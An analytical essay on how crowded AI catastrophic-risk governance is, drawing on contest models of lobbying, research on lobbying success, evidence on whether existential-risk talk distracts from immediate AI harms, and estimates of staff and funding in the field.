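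Another of their variants allows a draw, in which neither side wins the prize. The chance of winning becomes $x/(d+x+y)$, where $d$ is a constant. For people who want a new law, a draw is a defeat, because the existing law stays in force. The constant has the same effect on their chance of winning as $d$ more units of opposition, but opponents don't have to supply them. If $d$ is 80 and each side contributes 10, supporters have the same 10% chance, and the same marginal return of 0.009, as if they had contributed 10 against opposition of 90 with no chance of a draw.

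It's less certain that the total matters. Hirshleifer pointed out that Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the two efforts, and proposed an alternative that depends on their difference. Under that alternative, an extra unit of effort has the same effect at 10 against 10 as at 100 against 100, while under Tullock's formula it has a tenth of the effect in the larger contest. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio form can follow if luck multiplies the effect of effort, and the difference form if luck adds to it. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is obviously right for lobbying. But under either formula, a side that is already behind gains less from an extra unit of effort when its opponents increase theirs.

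### Majorities and increasing returns

Voting rules complicate this further. Suppose a committee has eleven members, so a bill needs six votes. If a lobbyist knew how everyone would vote, winning over a sixth member would change the outcome, but winning over a third or a seventh would make no difference.

Lobbyists rarely know that much. Suppose instead that each member independently has the same probability of voting for the bill, and that every ten-point increase in this probability costs the same:

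| Each member's chance of voting yes | Bill's chance of passing | Gain from the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 8% | 7 points |
| 40% | 25% | 17 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 60% | 75% | 25 points |
| 70% | 92% | 17 points |

Extra effort on a bill brings increasing returns until the vote is close and diminishing returns after that. It is therefore worth most when the outcome is in doubt, which may be when many people are already working on the bill.

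In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise charity evaluators for overlooking this pattern. They argue that evaluators often predict the effect of the next dollar from the effects of earlier ones, which they call "myopic marginalism". Their example is a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged by past results would never hire the second. They also cite footbinding in China, which had lasted a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families gave it up.

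Côté and Steuwer propose asking instead what groups of different sizes could achieve. In principle, the Shapley value then divides the credit by averaging each person's contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. The two people who lift the rock get half each. Côté and Steuwer admit that this takes far more information than donors ever have. For AI governance, their argument means that a donor can't conclude that a thirtieth advocate would be useless just because the first three made no progress in a legislature. But it doesn't show that thirty would be enough, and money spent on a coalition that never reaches the threshold may be wasted.

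Uncertainty makes thresholds less of an obstacle to small donors. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, discusses gifts to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Nobody could know whether one group's gifts would tip the election, so the sensible measure was their effect on the probability of winning. For a campaign that already had a lot of money, Broi expects this effect to be roughly proportional to the number of donors, or somewhat less. That seems right for a close race with big budgets, but less so for a new cause in a hostile legislature. In the committee example, the early steps are worth much less than the later ones even though the example includes uncertainty.

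### What research on lobbying has found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the most thorough test of whether resources win policy fights. It followed 98 issues in the United States for about four years each. To avoid studying only famous fights, the researchers drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more weight on the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and identified 214 sides, meaning sets of people who wanted the same outcome. In a later paper, Leech and Pfaff call the study the largest of its kind and the only one with randomly selected issues.

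On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying budgets, the side with the bigger budget won 52% of the time. The side with more campaign contributions won 47% of the time. The correlation between a side's overall resources and its success after two years was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

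In a Tullock contest between closely matched sides, the richer one wins barely more than half the time, even though every dollar affects the odds. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, therefore sets the bar too high when it reasons that if money bought influence, the richer side should have won 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Most of the sides in the study were evenly matched. The resources for and against change had a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy didn't change and 0.40 on issues where it did. The researchers think that money matters, and that its effect is hard to see partly because one side's mobilisation provokes the other's and partly because rich and poor groups often join the same side.

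Cases in which one side had a large advantage in resources are more informative, but Baumgartner and colleagues found only 19. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage in seven of these and kept the policy in six. Supporters of change had it in the other twelve and won five, or 42%. The researchers take these results as a sign that the richer side tends to win when the imbalance is large. The evidence looks weaker for supporters of change, because they won about as often as policy changed across the whole sample (41%).

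Their statistical models, which adjust for allies and opponents in government, do find an effect. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the defenders' estimated chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%, and the challengers' from 17% to 32%. For challengers, the effect was no longer statistically significant after four years. The administration's position made a bigger difference. When the administration pushed for change, the defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy fell from 88% to 29%. Presidents may pick fights they expect to win, which could explain some of that drop. Still, anyone estimating the odds of an AI bill should probably check the White House's position before comparing lobbying resources.

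The study also shows how hard it is to change policy even without organised opposition. On 25 of the 98 issues, no side was defending the existing policy. One proposal that faced no organised opposition would have abolished a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed repeal, and only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. The Senate had other priorities and let the bill stall. Supporters attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had gone. In the contest with draws, $y$ would be close to zero in this case and $d$ would be large.

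Money also buys more for some groups than for others. American banks have tried for decades to limit the growth of credit unions, and Leech and colleagues report that the banks, despite their wealth, have repeatedly lost. The credit unions had a friendly small-town image and a federal agency devoted to keeping them healthy. Jia and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each side's effort its own weight. If one dollar from group A does as much as five dollars from group B, A's share of spending understates its strength.

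Another well-known study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to contradict these findings. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) recounts that they looked at over 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. But Gilens and Page compared organised groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared organised groups with one another. Interest groups could dominate the public and still be evenly matched against one another. As Baumgartner and colleagues note, existing policy may also favour groups that won earlier fights. A study of attempts to change policy could therefore miss much of those groups' power.

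*Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 80% confidence to the view that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely to succeed than their poorer opponents, and 60% to the view that the balance of lobbying for and against a proposal affects the outcome. It gives 70% confidence to the view that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent in favour. If so, supporters of an AI bill would achieve less than opponents who spent the same amount.

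None of this shows whether the second million dollars spent on a bill achieves less than the first. In an online discussion of whether neglect predicts impact, one participant cited studies of lobbying and campaign finance as evidence of diminishing returns. The author whose argument was being discussed replied that neither study showed this. One had found that lobbying works better on issues with little public attention, which compares different issues rather than successive dollars on the same issue. The other described research in which advertising had no causal effect on who won general elections but did affect primaries and local races. The author added that majority rule seems to create increasing returns in politics. The objection to the evidence is sound, but the claim about majority rule is only partly right, because returns in the committee example diminish again once a bill is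 likely to pass.

### Which AI policy work has opponents

If developers of the most capable AI models fight a bill that would put duties on them, the outcome depends partly on both sides' efforts. To judge what another lobbyist would add, you need to know how much the other side is spending, whether the vote is likely to be close and what position the government takes. If the bill passes, the status quo then favors its supporters, because anyone who wants to repeal it has to change the law.

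Developing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models is much more like ordinary research. A company may dislike the results, but it can't easily make a test less accurate by hiring lobbyists. The logarithmic model is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the number of people already working on such tests matters more than their share of attention. Whether a government then requires the tests is again a contest between supporters and opponents.

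Administrative work, such as checking the safety reports that companies send to a regulator, often has roughly constant returns, as reading state bills does. Writing binding rules falls somewhere between administration and a contest, because an agency doesn't need a legislative majority for each rule, but companies can object and sue. The number of public comments may have little effect at this stage. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on US agencies, cites research in which form letters had less influence than sophisticated comments, but it also notes that scholars had yet to test whether larger campaigns help a coalition succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues' sample can't settle the question because it probably undercounts issues that only agencies or courts handle.

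The return on adding one person can therefore differ widely for the same headcount. Suppose that 40 of the invented field's 250 specialists lobby for a bill against 360 opposing lobbyists, and that 150 others do research. In the Tullock contest, one more lobbyist on the specialists' side adds about 0.23 percentage points to the bill's chance of passing. If the opposition grows to 760, the gain falls to 0.12 points, although the number of specialists hasn't changed. The value of one more researcher doesn't change either, unless the research is useful only if the bill passes.

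## Whether attention to one AI risk displaces another

Growth in the rest of AI policy hurts catastrophic-risk work only if it takes people, money or time that would otherwise have gone to that work. In the invented field, the rest of AI policy gained 3,850 people. If none of them would ever have worked on catastrophic risk, catastrophic-risk work lost nothing. If 2% would have, it lost 77 people and has 250 specialists instead of 327. If 10% would have, it lost 385 people and has 250 specialists instead of 635. The specialists' share is 5% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which one happened.

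The new staff may also help indirectly with catastrophic risk. A 2% loss is offset if each newcomer contributes 2% as much to that work as a specialist. Other AI topics can also bring in money and public interest that catastrophic-risk work would never have attracted by itself. Catastrophic risk then gets a smaller share of attention even though more work is done on it.

Most of the research concerns the opposite effect, which is whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from the harms that AI causes today.

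### The distraction claim

The argument became prominent in 2023. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such existential risks (threats of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) were speculative, and that discussing them drew attention away from bias, surveillance and job losses. The essay *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that made similar criticisms.

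Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* how the distraction would happen, which most critics didn't do. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention concentrates on a few topics. Richards and colleagues add that rules meant for one risk may obstruct rules for another. Limits on open-source AI models might make an uncontrollable system less likely, but they could also make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies.

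Attention is finite, but the attention one AI risk gains may come from topics other than AI. Richards and colleagues also expect extinction fears to take attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. Any attention taken from those topics isn't taken from other AI harms. A newspaper story about AI and copyright might replace one about AI and bioweapons or one about house prices.

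If AI topics compete for a fixed amount of attention, then work on bias and copyright takes attention away from work on catastrophic risk, and vice versa.

### Public concern

The best test of the distraction claim is about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, let nobody take part twice, and registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

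One group of participants read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers came to think this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it occurred. The third study used all three measures.

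The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Outcome | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
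| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, though only one is clearly different from zero. Even after reading about extinction, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

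The one result that fits the distraction claim, the second study's fall of 0.42 points in how serious participants thought immediate harms would be, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found a rise of 0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, although the studies differed: half of the participants in the second study were British, and each rated one statement per category instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair and is more cautious than their title.

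The relevant question for the argument about shares is the reverse one, whether headlines about immediate harms make people less worried about catastrophe. The experiments included the group needed to test this, and the article plots that group's ratings of existential risks, but its text gives no estimate of the effect. The data are public, so anyone could calculate one.

The effect may not be the same in both directions. A story about AI escaping human control makes AI look powerful, which may be why participants in the first study also thought it more capable of immediate harm. A story about a hiring program that rejects good candidates could make AI look dangerous in general, or too crude to threaten humanity.

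Some indirect evidence suggests that worries rise together. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story of AI harm raised readers' concern, especially the stories with an identifiable victim. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of a US survey, the people most alarmed about AI also gave the highest severity ratings to all six local driving hazards they were asked about. But perhaps some people worry about everything, in which case raising one worry wouldn't necessarily raise another.

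Psychologists have studied the same question for other dangers. One hypothesis is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat leaves less concern for old ones. Another is that worry spreads from one risk to others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalization. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other research finding that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic.

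One possible explanation is that people can stay worried about a problem while reading and talking about it less. The rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also allow worry to persist, because a participant can give every risk a ten. An editor, by contrast, has to choose what goes on the front page. The surveys included rankings too, which force a choice, but the article's main tests rely on the ratings.

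### News and online attention

In 1988, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk set out an influential model of how social problems compete for public attention. They treated attention as scarce and argued that every arena of public debate has a finite "carrying capacity". Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, gives their examples: newspapers have limited column space, congressional committees can hold only so many hearings, and foundations have only so much money to give away. In their model, dramatic problems with powerful backers tend to win, and a problem that succeeds in one arena often spreads to others.

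The internet has removed most of the limit on space, but readers still have limited time. Maratea cites figures from 2006 in which almost 90% of blogs received fewer than 100 visits a day, while a handful received more than 100,000.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, gave figures for the older limits on attention. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times ran about eight. Survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

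Zhu then followed three issues for 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, comparing front-page and evening-news coverage with polls about the most important problem facing the country. News about either the Gulf conflict or the federal deficit reduced public concern about the other, but increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes the increase to reporters speculating about economic damage.

Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The poll question also builds in some competition, because someone who names the war as the most important problem can't normally name the deficit too. A later study of a longer period, about 60 years of the US public agenda, also found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to CityU CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting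 Theory 3.0*.

Two AI risks have more in common than a war and a budget deficit. Attention to one could raise attention to the other, as news about the deficit raised concern about the recession, or the two could compete for the one AI story that an editor will run. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, found such competition within a single story. In the four months after South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster in 2014, attention to the government and attention to another target of blame displaced each other in news and social media.

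An analysis posted online in late 2023 used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in 14 other topics. The topics were current AI harms, such as algorithmic bias, and the people and organisations known for working on them. The author works in AI governance and leans towards the catastrophic-risk side.

Interest in existential risk had an effect indistinguishable from zero on interest in ten of the 14 topics. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in interest in the linguist Emily Bender and 0.3 in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The same rise went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and 0.1 in AI ethics. The author names only copyright as a possible case of distraction, but the 95%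 interval for AI ethics, from −0.24 to −0.02, also excludes zero.

These numbers measure cause and effect only under a strong assumption. The model allows for general interest in AI affecting interest in both existential risk and current harms, but it treats all other causes as independent of one another. A televised debate between Bender and someone who fears extinction would violate this assumption by raising interest in both. Copyright is also a poor measure because it covers far more than AI. The author accepts that the model is wrong and calls the evidence weak.

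The same analysis found that advocates focused on current harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. This is evidence against a severe distraction effect, but people can follow as many accounts as they like, so follower growth is weak evidence about competition for scarce attention.

More recent search data are relevant to the reverse effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite years of warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. In a test of campaign messages with 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest.

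Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use everyday harms to build demand for regulation that also reduces the larger risks. If that works, attention to chatbots and children helps catastrophic-risk policy even as it lowers catastrophic risk's share of attention. However, parents who want safer chatbots may have no interest in rules about bioweapons, and a jump in searches doesn't show that demand for one leads to demand for the other.

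Some evidence also comes from LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed extinction from AI. *From paperclips to bombs* finds that discussion there moved towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and that most authors on the forum wrote about the full range of risks instead of splitting into camps. A shift in this direction matters for the share argument, but it could occur either because members wrote less about extinction or because they wrote more about it and even more about other risks.

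### Legislators' time

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, describe attention as a bottleneck in government because time spent on one problem leaves less for others. Their data on the US Congress show that the limit tightens at later stages. Members introduced about 5,700 bills a year between 1973 and 1998. Committees held about 1,200 hearings a year between 1946 and 1999, and Congress passed about 330 laws a year between 1948 and 1998.

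Congress can work on many issues at once in its committees, but it narrows them down when it makes decisions. The political scientist Jonathan Lewallen examines this "serial shift" in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024). A growing number of AI bills is poor evidence of displacement, because an extra bill takes up little of anyone's time until a committee considers it.

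Whether an extra hearing on one AI risk displaces attention to another depends on where the time comes from. Suppose catastrophic AI risk would get 12 of 1,200 congressional hearings in a year. If 50 extra hearings on deepfakes replaced hearings evenly across all topics, catastrophic risk would lose half a hearing. But if a committee had set aside ten days for AI and moved five of them to deepfakes, catastrophic risk could lose all its days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the distraction debate, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

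The historical record fits partial displacement. In Jones and Baumgartner's data, hearings on social welfare peaked in 1968, hearings on the economy in 1981, and hearings on crime in 1983 and 1989, so attention seems to have shifted somewhat from one issue to another. But hearings on the economy and crime also increased during the wave of government activism from about 1964 to 1980, the same period in which welfare hearings peaked, so a rise in one topic didn't require an immediate fall in the others.

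Jones and Baumgartner found that Congress doesn't reliably give problems more attention as they get worse. It was fairly responsive to the economy and crime, but it gave poverty less attention when poverty was more severe. If other AI topics pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, Congress might not return to it even if the danger grew.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though the risk of extinction from AI had been in the news for months. The UK's AI Safety Summit that November was more selective, and three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. This difference is unsurprising, because adding a section to an executive order is easier than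 adding a roundtable to a short summit.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*, once accepted the distraction argument but has since called this a mistake. He sees the executive order as an early example of the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions benefiting from each other, despite their reluctance to work together. But some people worried about extinction complained in 2025 that hostility to AI ethics had made "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration and parts of Congress. If they are right, work on one AI risk can harm work on another even when the two don't compete for time.

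An earlier law could also make a later one less likely, for instance if legislators who pass a law on chatbots feel that they have dealt with AI.

### Philanthropic budgets

Displacement is unavoidable within a fixed budget. If a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI, every dollar it gives to work on employment is a dollar less for other AI topics. Displacement across funders is much less certain, because different foundations tend to support different kinds of work. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of groups concerned with current harms, while Open Philanthropy has been closely associated with work on catastrophic risk.

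The 2023 search analysis also covered grants and found no sign that groups working on current harms were losing money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the AI industry, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but gave no timetable.

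Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the publicity about extinction. The groups might also have received more money without that publicity.

Testing the reverse effect requires knowing what the ten philanthropies would have funded instead. If they would have funded education or civil rights, their $200 million lowers the catastrophic share of AI philanthropy without taking anything from catastrophic-risk work. That seems more likely for foundations with a long-standing interest in social justice. Displacement is more plausible for a donor who was already worried about extinction and then moved to a more tangible AI problem. Some people in the field fear that both money and talent will shift this way. Grant records don't distinguish these cases because they don't show what a donor would otherwise have funded.

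## Counts of staff and money

Counts of the real field are much rougher than the invented figures of 100 and 250 specialists. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count. It lists organisations with their founding years and estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs). It gives about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

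McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, but the staff number for each organisation is still an "intuitive guess". A reader noticed that the technical list included one research group twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese's text gives 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published table lists 45, whose staff add up to 489.

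### How fast the field has grown

An increase from 100 to 500 non-technical staff in three years is growth of 71% a year. McAleese reports only about 30% a year for non-technical FTEs, based on a straight line fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. Part of the gap exists because the figure of 100 comes from an older and shorter list.

The new list implies a different figure for 2022. McAleese's model assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded, and 294 of the 489 people in the table work at organisations that existed by the end of 2022. On this assumption, the field has since grown by only two thirds, or about 18% a year. That is probably too slow, because many of the older organisations were smaller in 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the largest non-governmental group on the list, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025, according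 to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). McAleese accepts that the model overstates early staffing. For instance, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety staff from 2010, when the company was founded.

The true growth since 2022 is therefore probably between 1.7-fold and 5-fold. In the logarithmic model, 1.7-fold growth would cut the marginal return by 40%, and 5-fold growth would cut it by 80%. The number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar is separate evidence for the high end. McAleese found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were over 300. But researchers choose their own tags, so the count may include people who work on other topics, such as facial recognition in schools.

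### Who belongs in the count

Five organisations on the non-technical list have remits much broader than catastrophic risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies technology and national security, and Epoch AI tracks trends in AI development. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute all work on the social effects of AI. Removing the five organisations' combined 95 FTEs cuts the total from 489 to 394.

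Removing all five organisations goes too far, since some of their staff work on catastrophic risk. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff were relevant, and expected the same problem at other broad groups. If a quarter of the staff at each of the five are relevant, the total is about 418. McAleese replied that the table already included a guess at the relevant fraction of each organisation, but some of these guesses may have been too high.

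Even the specialist groups do other work. GovAI accounts for 40 of the 489, and in 2025 it studied, among other things, how exposed company workforces are to AI, how AI affects lawyers' productivity and how much it costs to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. It also studied bioterrorism risk and the safety policies of AI companies, which clearly belong in the count.

Other readers thought the total was too low. One said that dozens of organisations were missing. Another, an academic, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many university researchers do such work without calling it AI safety, and the list probably misses institutes in China. The academic expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. McAleese agreed that the number was a proxy.

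A third reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for the same year was over 100. If each new list adds people who had already been working for years, the reader reasoned, the true technical count may be 50–100% higher than the present estimate. Part of the rise, however, comes from a change in McAleese's model, which used to start each organisation with one person and let it grow but now gives it full staff from its first year. Raising the governance count by the same 50–100% would give 734 to 978 people, but nobody has shown that this correction fits governance.

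### What 80,000 Hours has estimated

In an earlier estimate for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) put the whole field at 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton used stricter rules, leaving out people still training for the work and anyone whose work on other AI problems might help indirectly. Hilton also estimated that 800 people worked in complementary roles, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

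The estimate of 400 people combines three methods. Hilton estimated the relevant staff at each organisation in the AI Watch database, adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included academics, and adjusted McAleese's 2022 list. For governance and strategy, the methods gave averages of 151, 100 and 81 people. Their geometric mean is 107, close to McAleese's estimate of 100, but the two figures are not fully independent because one of the three methods starts from McAleese's list.

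Before December 2022, 80,000 Hours used a figure of 300 for the whole field. Hilton says the figure rose to 400 because the estimate improved, not because the field grew. Listing the published figures in order (300, 400, 1,100) makes this easy to miss.

80,000 Hours now thinks the field is larger still. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) says 1,100 is probably an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives a similar figure for all major AI risks and adds that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned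 but hasn't published.

None of these recent figures separates governance from technical work. If 45% of 3,000 people worked on governance, the same share as in McAleese's total, that would be 1,350 people. This is more than twelve times Hilton's figure of 107, but much of the difference comes from looser rules about whom to count.

Trainees make it harder to decide whom to count as staff. AI safety fellowships may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, mostly trained for research. Hilton would exclude them until they started work. GovAI's main fellowship had a record 74 participants in 2025, but each stayed for three months, so together they amount to 18.5 person-years.

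### Government institutes

Governments now employ some of the largest teams. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. McAleese listed it at 75 FTEs, 50 of them technical, so the 2025 total probably left out some of its staff.

The Institute tests advanced AI models before and after release. It has tested more than 30 so far, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that then housed it. Its research areas include cyberattacks, the control of misaligned AI systems and AI's ability to copy itself, but also human influence and societal resilience. When the government renamed the Institute in 2025, Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that it focused on serious risks with security implications. The examples were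 chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse.

The Institute's public overview doesn't divide the £66 million among these subjects. If the seven research areas it lists received equal amounts, and all but human influence and societal resilience counted as catastrophic-risk work, that work's share would be about £47 million. The true figure could be quite different. Much of this work is also technical research, which counts as governance only in the sense that a government does it to decide what to require of companies.

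In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute. Spread over four years, that would raise its budget by £30 million a year, or 45%. The same package contains £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. This spending lowers the risk of a catastrophe that AI might help to cause, so it counts as at least indirect effort, but most of it is for biosecurity rather than AI governance.

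The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit in charge had 36 staff. By October the figure was about 40, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which also describes staffing and budget constraints on enforcement. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

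This unit mostly covers catastrophic risk. ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) gives the Commission's list of systemic risks: incidents involving nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical hazards, humans losing control of AI, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and harm to fundamental rights. The first three clearly fit the definition of catastrophic-risk governance used here, and the last two mostly don't. McAleese's estimate of 50 for the AI Office may therefore be somewhat too high.

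The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the smallest of the three. McAleese estimates from public information that it has 10 FTEs. The center is also responsible for technical standards and assessments of foreign AI systems, so some of the 10 may not work on catastrophic risk.

### Donors and political committees

Philanthropic totals are less reliable than headcounts. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That figure covers technical research as well as governance, and it excludes spending by governments and AI companies. 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI. Funding appears to have more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, but the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of spending.

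These counts mostly leave out political money, which has grown. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 elections.

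The $20 million would be a large addition to philanthropic spending on AI safety, about a sixth of the 2024 total. But it would be only a sixth of the combined $120 million in these two commitments, and opponents' spending affects what the next dollar achieves in a contest. Adding the gift to a total for "AI safety funding" hides this effect, because the total also includes grants that no one is spending $100 million to oppose, such as a grant to a researcher who tests models.

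### Scores on the crowdedness scale

The table below converts these headcounts to scores on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, where a score two points higher means a tenth as many people work on the problem.

| What the count includes | FTEs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy, Hilton's three methods combined | 107 | 7.9 |
| McAleese's non-technical list, without the five broad groups and the UK, EU and US government bodies | 309 | 7.0 |
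| The same list without the five broad groups | 394 | 6.8 |
| The whole non-technical list | 489 | 6.6 |
| The whole list, doubled for missing people | 978 | 6.0 |
| McAleese's total, technical and non-technical | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| All major AI risks, reading "a few thousand" as 3,000 | 3,000 | 5.0 |

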